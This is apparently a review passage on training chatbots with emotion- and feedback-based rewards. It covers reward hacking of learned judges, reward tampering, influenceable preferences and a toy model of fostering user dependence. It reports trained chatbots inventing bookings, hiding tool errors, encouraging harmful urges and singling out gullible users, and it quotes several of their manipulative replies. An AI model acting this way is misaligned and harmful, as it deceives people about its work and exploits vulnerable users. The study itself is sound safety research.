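A user can calm down and still not want to talk to the chatbot again, so *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps two scores from 0 to 100. One is for negative emotion. The other is for the relationship, and reflects how much the user trusts the chatbot and is willing to engage with it. Each scenario has its own starting point and its own definitions of success and failure on both scales. Success is meant to be realistic, so when the chatbot has to refuse a request, the user only has to end up less frustrated and still willing to talk.

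Suppose the chatbot has to apologise for a mistake. The user's negative emotion starts at 80 and must fall to 30 for success, while the relationship starts at 10 and must rise to 50. If negative emotion falls to 55, it has gone halfway to success and scores 0.5. If the relationship rises to 20, it has gone a quarter of the way and scores 0.25. The reward is the average of the two scores, 0.375. Movement toward failure scores negatively, down to −1.

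Zhu and colleagues also use the change in the user's emotion after each reply. In ordinary GRPO, every reply in a good conversation gets the same credit, even one that made the user angrier. Their version subtracts the conversation's average change from the change after each reply, multiplies the result by 15, and adds it to the usual advantage. If the changes after three replies are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.04, the average is 0.03 and the adjustments are +1.05, −1.20 and +0.15. These add up to zero, so they shift credit from worse replies to better ones without raising the conversation's total credit.

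The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with a larger model, Qwen3-Max, playing the user. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100. Without the credit for individual replies, the score reached only −4.9, and without subtracting the average, it reached +10.0. The table compares the trained model with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested without extra training.

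| What the chatbot has to do | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort someone after a bad event | −43.3 | +43.5 | +56.5 |
| Start a friendly conversation | +14.6 | +37.8 | +43.8 |
| Regain trust after its own mistake | −35.9 | +15.6 | +17.9 |
| Keep to a limit under pressure | −21.4 | +0.2 | −14.6 |

All 15 models scored below zero at keeping to a limit under pressure, meaning they left the user in a worse state than at the start. Some refused stiffly, and others wrote long, polite replies that missed the user's concern. RLVER has no such scenarios. All its characters come for support, so its chatbot gets no training in disappointing someone for a good reason.

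Zhu and colleagues checked their results with a second simulator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found that each simulator model ranked higher when it also played the user. Of the 15 models, Qwen3-Max ranked third with itself as the user and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself and tenth with Qwen3-Max. The trained 8B model scored lower with the unfamiliar simulator, at +16.6 instead of +22.4. Most of the drop was in comforting and friendly conversation, where success depends most on taste.

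Training raised the model's score on RLVER's test, the Sentient Benchmark, from 16.3 to 28.7. The RLVER model gained 66 points, compared with about 12 here, but it was trained with the same simulated user that appears in the test. The comparison is rough because the two projects differ in their starting models, scenarios and rewards, but it suggests that much of RLVER's gain came from learning which responses one particular simulator scores highly.

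### Learned judges and the chatbots that fooled them

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a companion chatbot from the company NatureSelect. They object that in SAGE one model both plays the user and awards the score, which could bias the result. Two separate, specially trained language models judge their chatbot's replies. One decides whether a reply reads as if a person wrote it. The other infers from the conversation what sort of person the user is, and decides whether the reply is more empathetic than a reference answer written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chatbot's reward is one point for each judge the reply satisfies.

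These judges rate the reply rather than the feeling it causes, so the reward is less directly based on the user's emotions than RLVER's. Zhang, Sun and colleagues defend this by arguing that people are unreliable about their own needs. Someone who says they like lively, emotional replies may want calm, practical help in a stressful week.

The paper is unusually frank about reward hacking, which took a different form with each judge the team tried:

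- **A general-purpose model with written instructions.** The chatbot learned to produce strange text that the judge accepted as human, while the reward kept rising. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 told human from machine replies correctly in only 42% to 51% of cases.
- **A trained judge that saw only the reply.** This judge was right in 91% of cases, but the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding replies that didn't make sense in the conversation.
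- **A model that gave each reply a numerical score for empathy.** The chatbot's replies grew within a few training steps to the maximum length allowed. The better replies in the judge's training data had usually been the longer ones, and the judge had learned to prefer length.

The judges' accuracy on test cases poorly predicted how well they would work in training. The judge that overrated long replies had picked the better of two replies in 98% of test cases. The judge that the team finally used scored 93%, though on a stricter test. On the hardest examples, which were texts that an earlier judge had misjudged, a judge that saw only the reply was right 91% of the time. A judge that saw the whole conversation was right only 31% of the time, yet it was the one that worked in training. A chatbot in training keeps producing new replies until it finds a kind that the judge overrates, and a fixed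 test set may not include that kind.

With the numerical judge, comparing each reply with a reference answer delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the score with a yes or no also delayed it, but neither change prevented it. The judge that the team finally used for empathy writes out its reasoning before deciding, and with it the reward rose steadily without a sudden jump in length.

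The finished 32-billion-parameter chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult simulated conversations, while the model it started from succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged that test and wrote the reference answers, so the evaluation shares a weakness with RLVER's. The chatbot's score on the company's own test of memory and common sense fell from 45 to 35, which the team attributes mainly to the imitation training before reinforcement learning.

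The simulator that produces RLVER's reward is a general-purpose model with long written instructions, much like the judge that accepted strange text as human-written. The simulator may be harder to fool, because simulating a person's mood is a different task from judging whether a person wrote something. Finding out would require deliberately searching for nonsense that raises the score, much as Larson searched for ways to cheat a laughter reward.

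### Simulated users and real ones

People who talk to simulated users often find them too easy to deal with. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), volunteers trained in peer support practised with a simulated client in distress. Most of the client's messages were believable enough to keep them engaged, but two volunteers found the client unusually cooperative or emotionally stable, and another said that real people blurt things out instead of speaking in paragraphs.

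*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured the difference on a larger scale, with 451 people and 31 simulators doing the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar in writing style, and they rarely showed realistic frustration. They also gave more positive feedback than people did, and AI agents succeeded more often with them. The tasks were practical, so the gap may be larger or smaller in conversations about feelings.

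In a related experiment on emotional support, *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) replaced a uniform set of simulated help seekers with a more varied one, and the chatbots' scores dropped. To check whether the automatic judge was just reacting to gloomier users, two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the conversations. Their scores dropped even more than the judge's on most skills. For identifying the user's problem, their scores fell by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.73 for the judge.

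People broadly agreed with the simulators' ranking of chatbots, but differed on which were best. In Zhu and colleagues' study, people talked to pairs of anonymous models and chose the one that handled the scenario better. Their ranking, based on more than 4,000 choices, had a correlation of 0.82 with the Qwen3-Max simulator's and 0.70 with the DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulator's. But people ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, while the simulators ranked it fourth and fifth, and they ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both simulators put first, fourth. The researchers think people liked the way Gemini took the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together". The comparison didn't include the models that Zhu and colleagues had trained, so it doesn't show whether people would notice that those models had improved.

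Feng and colleagues had paid workers complete set tasks with their trained assistant and then rate how they felt on a five-point scale. The version trained on both sentiment and task success averaged 4.22, compared with 4.05 for a version without emotion or reinforcement learning. With about 100 ratings for each version and no reported significance test between the two, this is only weak evidence that the benefit carries over to real people. The trained assistant also asked clarifying questions more often (73% compared with 53%), which may have pleased people as much as any warmth in its tone. The workers wrote much shorter requests than the simulated customer did.

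Researchers are trying to make simulators more lifelike. *EmoHarbor* (2026) gives its simulated users detailed inner lives, though its authors concede that preset profiles may miss how complex and unpredictable people are. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the simulator itself. A judge compares a real user's message with a simulated one and rates, from 1 to 7, which is more likely to be human. The simulator gets no extra reward for ratings above 5, because a message that seems much more human than a real one is probably exploiting the judge.

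Even a perfect simulator would reproduce people's blind spots. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), chatbots playing a friend endorsed the user's view of a conflict more often than those playing a therapist. Ordinary readers rated both styles about equally helpful and desirable. When asked to spot the endorsements, a majority of them caught only 60% of the cases that experts had confirmed. RLVER's chatbot also plays a friend, and 66 of its 500 simulated training users want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Real people's reactions would be authentic, but people who are pleased to hear that they are blameless would still give high scores to a chatbot that told them so.

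## Why could pleasing people go wrong in principle?

Rewarding agents for the emotions they evoke could encourage flattery and cause other problems even if feelings were measured perfectly. These problems could get worse as agents become more capable. Researchers debated such problems long before anyone trained chatbots on emotion scores. The debate began with a proposal to protect people from highly intelligent machines by making human happiness the machines' reward.

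### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made the proposal in his column *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), where he predicted intelligent machines within about a century and far more intelligent ones soon after. He did not trust rules like those of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which forbid robots to harm people, because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could search them for loopholes.

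In the first stage of Hibbard's alternative, fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language. In the second, engineers would build this learned ability into more complex machines as a permanent source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The complex machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and these predictions would serve as further rewards. This was in effect an affective reward, supplied by an affect model, for machines in contact with everyone on Earth.

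Hibbard himself warned against rewarding a machine for average happiness, because the average can rise without anyone becoming happier. Suppose nine people rate their happiness at 8 and a tenth rates theirs at 2, so that the average is 7.4. If the tenth person dies, the average rises to 8. Hibbard instead took a mother's love for her children as his model, because she values each child and gives her energy where it is most needed.

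### What counts as a smile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the proposal would be fatal if anyone carried it out. In a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in a mailing-list reply, he objected that a drug causing euphoria or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a reward. In a later and better-known version of the objection, the machine fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

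In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a program that learns from pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and pictures of frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these labels, but so does a rule that also accepts microscopic smiley faces. Perfect accuracy on the training pictures therefore can't show which rule the program has learned.

Many rules can fit the same labelled pictures. A picture of three pixels, each black or white, can take 8 forms, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting these pictures into smiles and non-smiles. Each label halves the number of rules that still fit. After five labels, 8 rules remain, and they cover every possible way of sorting the other three pictures. For black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side, there are 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible rules, so no realistic set of labels could narrow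 them down to one. The program's built-in bias toward some rules over others determines which of the remaining rules it learns.

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes happiness more accurately than any person, and that tiny pictures of smiles would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that Yudkowsky's scenario is self-contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

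Yudkowsky (2006) replied in an email that a machine can easily tell two things apart because their pixels differ, but that making it count only one of them as a smile is difficult. Hibbard (2006) countered that people broadly agree about what is human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He had already revised his design in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning from people's agreement instead of staying fixed. Yudkowsky thought this left the same problem in another form, since a machine could also manufacture agreement, for instance with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

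Much of this disagreement comes from treating the machine as a single mind. In the 2001 design, the agent's reward comes from a recogniser that simpler machines learned earlier. A superintelligent agent would certainly know that a smiley face isn't a happy person, but that knowledge wouldn't change the recogniser. If the recogniser accepts smiley faces, greater intelligence just makes the agent better at producing them. Larson's laughter reward had the same weakness on a small scale, because it rose sharply when a reply ended in "Haha!", regardless of what the chatbot knew about jokes.

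Hibbard's reply therefore needs the recogniser to improve along with the agent, as he intended in his 2004 revision. Yudkowsky (2006) doubted that corrections would come in time. He argued that nobody will label microscopic smiley faces as mistakes while the machine is too weak to make them, and that once it can, their vast number will outweigh any frowns from the people watching.

But Yudkowsky's argument shows only that the training labels alone can't rule out a bad rule, not that a program will learn one. Some language models rate the emotion in short texts much as readers do, so they have evidently learned something close to the human categories for ordinary cases. The danger is in unusual cases, which an agent seeking a higher reward may well find. NatureSelect's companion chatbot found such cases when it produced strange text that its judge accepted as human.

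### Real smiles for the wrong reason

*Magical Categories* then supposes that Hibbard's recogniser accepts exactly the facial expressions he would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Better recognition would not prevent this, because these would still be smiles on human faces.

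Hibbard had answered a similar objection about drugs in 2003. He argued that an intelligent machine predicts the long-term effects of its actions, so it would learn that happiness goes with a loving family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and that drug addiction goes with unhappiness. He gave himself as an example, saying that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

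This is a good answer if the drug later makes people miserable and the machine's reward falls when it does, but not if the drug keeps working. The example of his marriage also assumes what Hibbard needed to show, that an agent trained on happy voices would come to care about the speakers, because he presumably already cared about his wife and not only about the sound of her voice.

### Hibbard's concession

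In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), Hibbard conceded that his idea was wrong. By then he wanted the machine to value people's "long-term life satisfaction", but he accepted that it could maximise this reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He credited the general problem to the researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and called the argument about smiley faces, which Yudkowsky had made famous, moot.

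The modified people in this scenario would really be satisfied, for as long as they lived. Hibbard's earlier defences, accurate recognition and long-term prediction, would therefore not prevent the scenario, even if the recogniser were perfect and the machine could predict as far ahead as he wanted.

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) describes the error mathematically. If the machine's reward is the average of how people will judge their lives in the future, the machine can raise it by changing those people. Hibbard proposed letting people as they are now judge the possible futures. He also counted only people alive when the machine starts, so that it would gain nothing by creating people who were easy to please.

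In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard still disagrees with Yudkowsky about learning and expects very intelligent machines to be able to learn what humans value. He worries more about a machine that accurately knows the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominates everyone else for their benefit. Hibbard (2019) compares his work with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and again warns against using AI to engineer people's preferences. He leaves open how people today would value futures in which their values had changed.

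### The case for rewarding satisfaction

Jaques and colleagues, who used viewers' smiles to improve a drawing program, are more hopeful. They argue that an agent motivated by the satisfaction people express will be less likely to act against human interests, because it has to learn which aspects of a task matter to people. They imagine a home assistant that hears anger or frustration in its owner's voice and learns not to repeat whatever caused it, so the owner would not need to write a rule against every possible annoyance.

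Rewarding an agent for pleasing people seems better than having it ignore them. A cleaning robot rewarded only for collecting dirt has no reason to avoid waking a baby, but it would have one if it also lost reward when the parents groaned. The argument is strongest when harm quickly shows up in people's reactions and the easiest way for the agent to improve those reactions is to do its job well. Otherwise, a home assistant might learn to stop mentioning an unpaid bill because the reminder upsets people.

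Jaques and colleagues gave the claim as a reason for their research but did not test it. Their program could only change what it drew, so it could do little to harm anyone or alter what its viewers liked.

### Misfires, bad routes and changed people

The dispute mixes up three failures that need different remedies.

| Failure | Example | Would a perfect measure of present feelings prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
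| The proxy misfires | A badly designed web form makes people smile in frustration | Yes |
| A bad route leads to the right reaction | A booking assistant reassures a customer about a room that doesn't exist | No |
| The person changes | A companion chatbot discourages a user from seeing friends until its messages are the best part of the day | No |

Microscopic smiley faces are a misfire because nobody is happy. A face wired into a permanent smile is also a misfire, at least if the designer wanted happiness rather than smiles. A drug that made the person truly happy would produce the right feeling by a bad route. The racing agent that drove off the road may also have found a bad route, if people really are excited by their own mistakes.

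Changing someone differs from deceiving them once because the change affects every later reward. Changing people is also harder to condemn in general, since teachers and therapists do it, often with people's consent and to their benefit.

### Tampering with the source of the reward

An agent has an incentive to interfere with whatever produces its reward if doing so brings more reward than its intended task does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem by distinguishing the observed reward, which the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the reward function matched what the designer wanted.

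In their example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. The designer intends it to gain 1 for each diamond in a goal area and lose 1 for each rock. But the agent can step on two squares that switch the values of diamonds and rocks between −1 and +1. A standard agent does best by setting both values to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, its observed reward is 3 at every step, while the intended reward is −1.

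Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering, because the agent changes the rule that turns events into rewards. In input tampering, the agent instead corrupts the information that the rule uses. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. A robot rewarded for smiles could similarly hold a photograph of a smiling child in front of its camera.

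If a reward model is learned from people's feedback, an agent can also influence the people who give it, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls feedback tampering. For example, an agent might persuade its raters that short, cheerful answers are always best.

Many cases of reward hacking involve no tampering. For example, the game agents that stayed in one exciting spot did not alter the arousal model or the information it received about the game.

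Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. They draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and look for a path from the agent's action, through the source of the reward, to the reward. The agent can gain by influencing the source only if there is such a path, and even then, whether it gains depends on the probabilities and rewards involved.

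An affective reward is designed to depend on a person's feelings, so the diagram always contains a path from the agent's action through those feelings to the reward. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". They would count this as tampering if the algorithm's intended task is to provide useful content. But a chatbot meant to comfort people is supposed to influence their emotions, and the diagram shows the same path whether it does so with a kind word or a comforting lie.

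Mathematics alone can't distinguish acceptable ways of causing a feeling from unacceptable ones. In Everitt and colleagues' framework, whether an agent has tampered with its reward function depends on conditions the designer assumed would hold, such as that the agent won't avoid a user who wants to correct it. The designer of an affective reward would likewise have to specify which ways of causing a feeling are acceptable. Everitt and colleagues describe agents with no incentive to tamper, but their designs don't specify what the reward should be.

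An agent can tamper only with what its actions can affect. The agents trained on recorded excitement could not influence the players whose excitement was recorded, but a classroom robot or a chatbot with a regular user can influence the person whose reactions determine its next reward.

### When the judge can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable, θ, to the Markov decision process for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change θ as well as the outside world, and each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The same action can therefore earn a different reward after the person has changed.

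Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so showing him one earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one earns +100. Suppose doing nothing earns 0. Showing him conspiracy theories earns a total of 0 over two steps and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three. If each reward depends on how Bob feels at the time, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him.

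The original Bob would want the system to never show him conspiracy theories, even if he later came to believe them, but the converted Bob would want it to always show them, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best by both standards, a case Carroll and colleagues call "normatively ambiguous".

The rewards alone don't show that only the original Bob should count. Suppose a coach persuades someone who hates exercise to take up running, and the person comes to love it. The rewards could be the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable.

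Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's development under the agent's policy with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent has an incentive to influence the person if every optimal policy changes that development. They prove that such incentives arise under fairly weak conditions in a simple kind of world, where actions have predictable results and one action changes the person permanently. If the changed person can yield a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. The difference can be tiny, because over enough time the extra reward makes up for any initial loss of reward.

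Choosing more carefully whose judgement counts may not fully solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections altogether |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old wishes or make the later person miserable |
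| Natural shifts | The person's at each moment, as it would have been without the agent | Gives no credit for helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the agent may not alter how the person develops | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Allows quick tricks and makes the agent less capable |
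| Privileged | One version of the person that the designer considers right | Someone has to decide which version that is |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version of the person must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

A robot uses the real-time objective if it is rewarded for each smile as it appears. RLVER's reward depends on the user's mood when the conversation ends, so it is closer to the final objective. Hibbard's 2012 remedy resembles the initial objective.

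Carroll and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the initial objective with Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry would make him unhappy. An AI assistant that serves his present ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Derek would then earn −10 at every step by his new standards, but this would still count as success under the initial objective. Hibbard planned for the machine to keep relearning people's values, which would help Derek, but relearning is not always enough, because a person an agent has already changed may sincerely ask to stay that way.

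Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could learn to help people in acceptable ways as those people change. People manage this with friends and children without a theory of whether the earlier or later self should decide.

### When fostering dependence pays

A small model shows how ordinary the incentive can be. Suppose a companion chatbot talks to a lonely user every day and receives a reward for the user's pleasure. It can choose one of two strategies:

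- **Helping.** It gives useful support and encourages the user to see friends. The reward is 1 at every step.
- **Fostering dependence.** It discourages other friendships. The reward is 0 at the first step, while the user resists, and 3 at every later step, because the user now has little else to enjoy.

With discount factor γ, the total rewards are:

- helping: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- dependence: 0 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3γ/(1 − γ)

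At γ = 0.9, helping is worth 10 and dependence is worth 27. The totals are equal at γ = 1/3, so an agent that maximises its reward prefers helping below that value and dependence above it. Few designers would choose a γ that low, because the agent would hardly consider anything more than a few steps ahead.

The total reward may differ greatly from the effect on the user. Suppose that each day of dependence makes the user's life 1 unit worse overall, despite the pleasure. By the same arithmetic, the strategy that earns the chatbot a reward of 27 makes the user's life 9 units worse.

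Strong initial resistance from the user doesn't change the result much. If the chatbot's attempt to isolate the user earned −10 at the first step instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to about 0.85, still below 0.9. The reward after the user becomes dependent matters more. If it were 1.1 instead of 3, the threshold would be about 0.91, and if it never exceeded 1, helping would always earn the chatbot more.

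The numbers are invented, so the model can't show how common the problem is. It also assumes that the chatbot can always make the user dependent in one step, and that the user never leaves or recovers. A chatbot that couldn't tell which users would become dependent might do better by helping all of them. If trying to make users dependent worked only 30% of the time and drove away everyone else, its value at γ = 0.9 would fall from 27 to 8.1, less than the 10 for helping.

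Another assumption is that the agent keeps earning rewards from the same person for a long time. RLVER's training uses short, separate conversations, so its chatbot would gain nothing from making a user return the next day. It could still gain from changing the user early in a conversation. With no discounting, making the user dependent earns more reward than helping, by 3 to 2, over only two steps.

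The model also assumes an agent that maximises its reward, which real training doesn't guarantee. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), agents are more likely to learn goals that consistently go together with reward during training. A chatbot might therefore learn to help people, if helping usually pleased them, and continue to help even where manipulation would earn more reward. It might also learn to seek high scores, or some mixture of the two. Training would still reinforce manipulation if the chatbot tried it, and experiments have found trained models that do manipulate.

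### Would better recognition or a shorter horizon be enough?

Better recognition would prevent misfires. A program that could tell frustrated smiles from delighted ones would not reward the badly designed web form, and a good enough recogniser would not count microscopic smiley faces. In the dependence model, though, the reward of 3 accurately measures the user's pleasure, so better recognition changes nothing. It would help only if it measured something other than pleasure, such as how the user's life was going.

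A shorter horizon makes dependence less attractive. It can also prevent some forms of influence, since an agent can't learn a ten-step manipulation from five-step conversations. But it may hide harm that a longer horizon would reveal. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead would always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

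Both effects can appear in the same case. Suppose the dependent user enjoys the chatbot for four steps, and the chatbot earns a reward of 3 at each one. The user then becomes unhappy and resentful, and the chatbot earns −2 at every later step.

| γ | Helping | Lasting dependence | Dependence that turns sour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 27.0 | −2.5 |

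If dependence later makes the user unhappy, the chatbot fosters it when the discount factor γ is between about 0.34 and 0.76, and helps the user otherwise. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 as a precaution would therefore make the chatbot foster dependence. Raising γ back to 0.9 works only if the user's later unhappiness affects the reward, which it can't if the user has stopped writing. If the dependence lasts, a high γ makes the problem worse.

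Shortening the horizon to one step also creates a problem. A tutor that considers only the child's next reaction has no incentive to set a hard exercise that will please the child only after they solve it.

An agent can manipulate someone even in a single step if the person judges the result afterwards. Showing Bob one conspiracy theory earns −100 by his original standards but +100 if he judges it after becoming a believer. A similar problem arises for chatbots trained on emotion scores. The simulated user reports its feelings after reading the reply, so a user convinced by a false reply already believes it when scoring it.

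## Does training on users' reactions teach manipulation?

Bob's conversion and the dependent chatbot user show that an agent could gain from manipulating people, but not that a language model would learn to do it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether one would by training chatbots on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. These ratings measure approval, so they track emotion only indirectly. The test is still relevant to affective rewards because a reply that pleases a simulated user tends to raise both the approval rating and the emotion score.

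Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It had already undergone safety training and behaved well in almost all the test situations.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

The training repeats four steps:

1. **Talk.** The chatbot talks to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never met the same one twice in a training run.
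2. **Rate.** A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by the model's probability for each rating. If it gives 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 6, the score is 7.2.
3. **Select.** The best sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs down. In a batch of 160, that makes ten of each.
4. **Update.** An algorithm called KTO makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like those with a thumbs up and less likely to write replies like those with a thumbs down.

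KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Ordinary preference training needs pairs of replies, but users of a real chatbot usually see one reply and at most click a thumb. KTO can learn from that. For each marked reply it calculates

r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model)

where the reference model is a frozen, earlier copy. For a reply with a thumbs up, KTO tries to raise σ(β(r − z)), and for one with a thumbs down, σ(β(z − r)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, z is a measure of how far the new model has drifted from the reference overall, and β sets how soon the curve flattens.

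Williams and colleagues used β = 0.1. If z is 0, raising r from 0 to 30 lifts the value of a thumbs-up reply from 0.50 to 0.95, while raising it from 30 to 60 adds less than 0.05. In a 300-word reply, r = 30 means each word has become about 10% more likely on average. KTO therefore pushes the model towards a reply only weakly once that reply has become much more likely.

The chatbot can learn a harmful reply only if it happens to write one, or something slightly like one, and a user rates it highly, because nothing in the procedure searches for ways to manipulate users. Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

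### What the chatbots learned

| Setting | Situation | What users rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk (one reply) | A user describes an urge to drink, gamble, steal or the like | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical help |
| Booking (two replies) | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Apparent success | To invent a booking, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
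| Risky acts (two replies) | A user is unsure about something like skipping medication | The conversation after doing it and enjoying it | To play down the dangers |
| Politics (one reply) | A user's question hints at an ideology | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medicine from the pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

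The setting with risky acts most resembles the influenceable rewards of the previous section. A language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's first reply, and the program used that estimate to draw the outcome at random. Users who went ahead returned in a good mood and rated the next reply more highly. The chatbot could therefore get higher ratings by changing what the user did, and it learned not to mention the bad consequences. It told a transplant patient considering skipping a dose of an essential drug to "trust your gut".

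Political sycophancy was already high before training and rose further. Only one of the four ideological groups received particularly harmful replies, a large difference between groups that the average does not show.

Harmful behaviour also rose in three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters. A simpler training method, which only imitates the best conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Some of the behaviour also spread to settings a chatbot had not been trained on. A chatbot trained only on risky acts consistently lied about bookings.

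### Targeting 2% of the users

In the first therapy experiments, every user rewarded bad advice. Williams and colleagues call such users "gameable" and accept that many real people would prefer a hard truth, so they mixed in users who rewarded compassionate, sensible replies. The chatbot could read notes about each user. These described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

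Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest properly. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and wife. Both send the same message and differ only in character traits. The chatbot praises the independent Mateo for admitting the harm and offers to explore its causes. It tells the gullible Mateo that his staff and family are to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

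Some invented ratings show why a small minority is enough. Suppose gameable users give encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 3, while other users give them 3 and 8. If a share p of users is gameable and the chatbot can't tell who they are, the average ratings are:

- encouragement: 9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p
- honest advice: 3p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 5p

Encouragement earns more on average only if p is above 5/11, or about 45%. At 2%, honest advice earns 7.9 and encouragement earns 3.1. But if the notes identify the gameable users, the chatbot can earn 9 from them and 8 from everyone else, whatever p is. Their share affects only how soon the chatbot meets enough of them to learn the difference. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a shorter account of the work, likewise suggests that the number of such users in the data matters more than their percentage.

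In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the word "gullible" with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot still learned to target the gameable users, and did so faster than when they were described as gullible. When users of both kinds started with identical messages and no notes, the chatbot had to judge from their next message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

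The colour test also limits what the experiment shows about vulnerability. The chatbot could learn that a certain cue went with a certain taste in replies, both written by the researchers, without needing to understand that a gullible person is easy to exploit. A company that gives a chatbot a memory of its users would supply plenty of cues, but it is unclear how closely they would match people's tastes.

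### How the chatbot justified its advice

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. It occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness, but much more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot argued that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right" and recommended the drug anyway.

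The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". When asked whether it is ever excusable to recommend drug use, the same chatbot said no. It also reasoned sensibly about a user with the same addiction but more independent traits.

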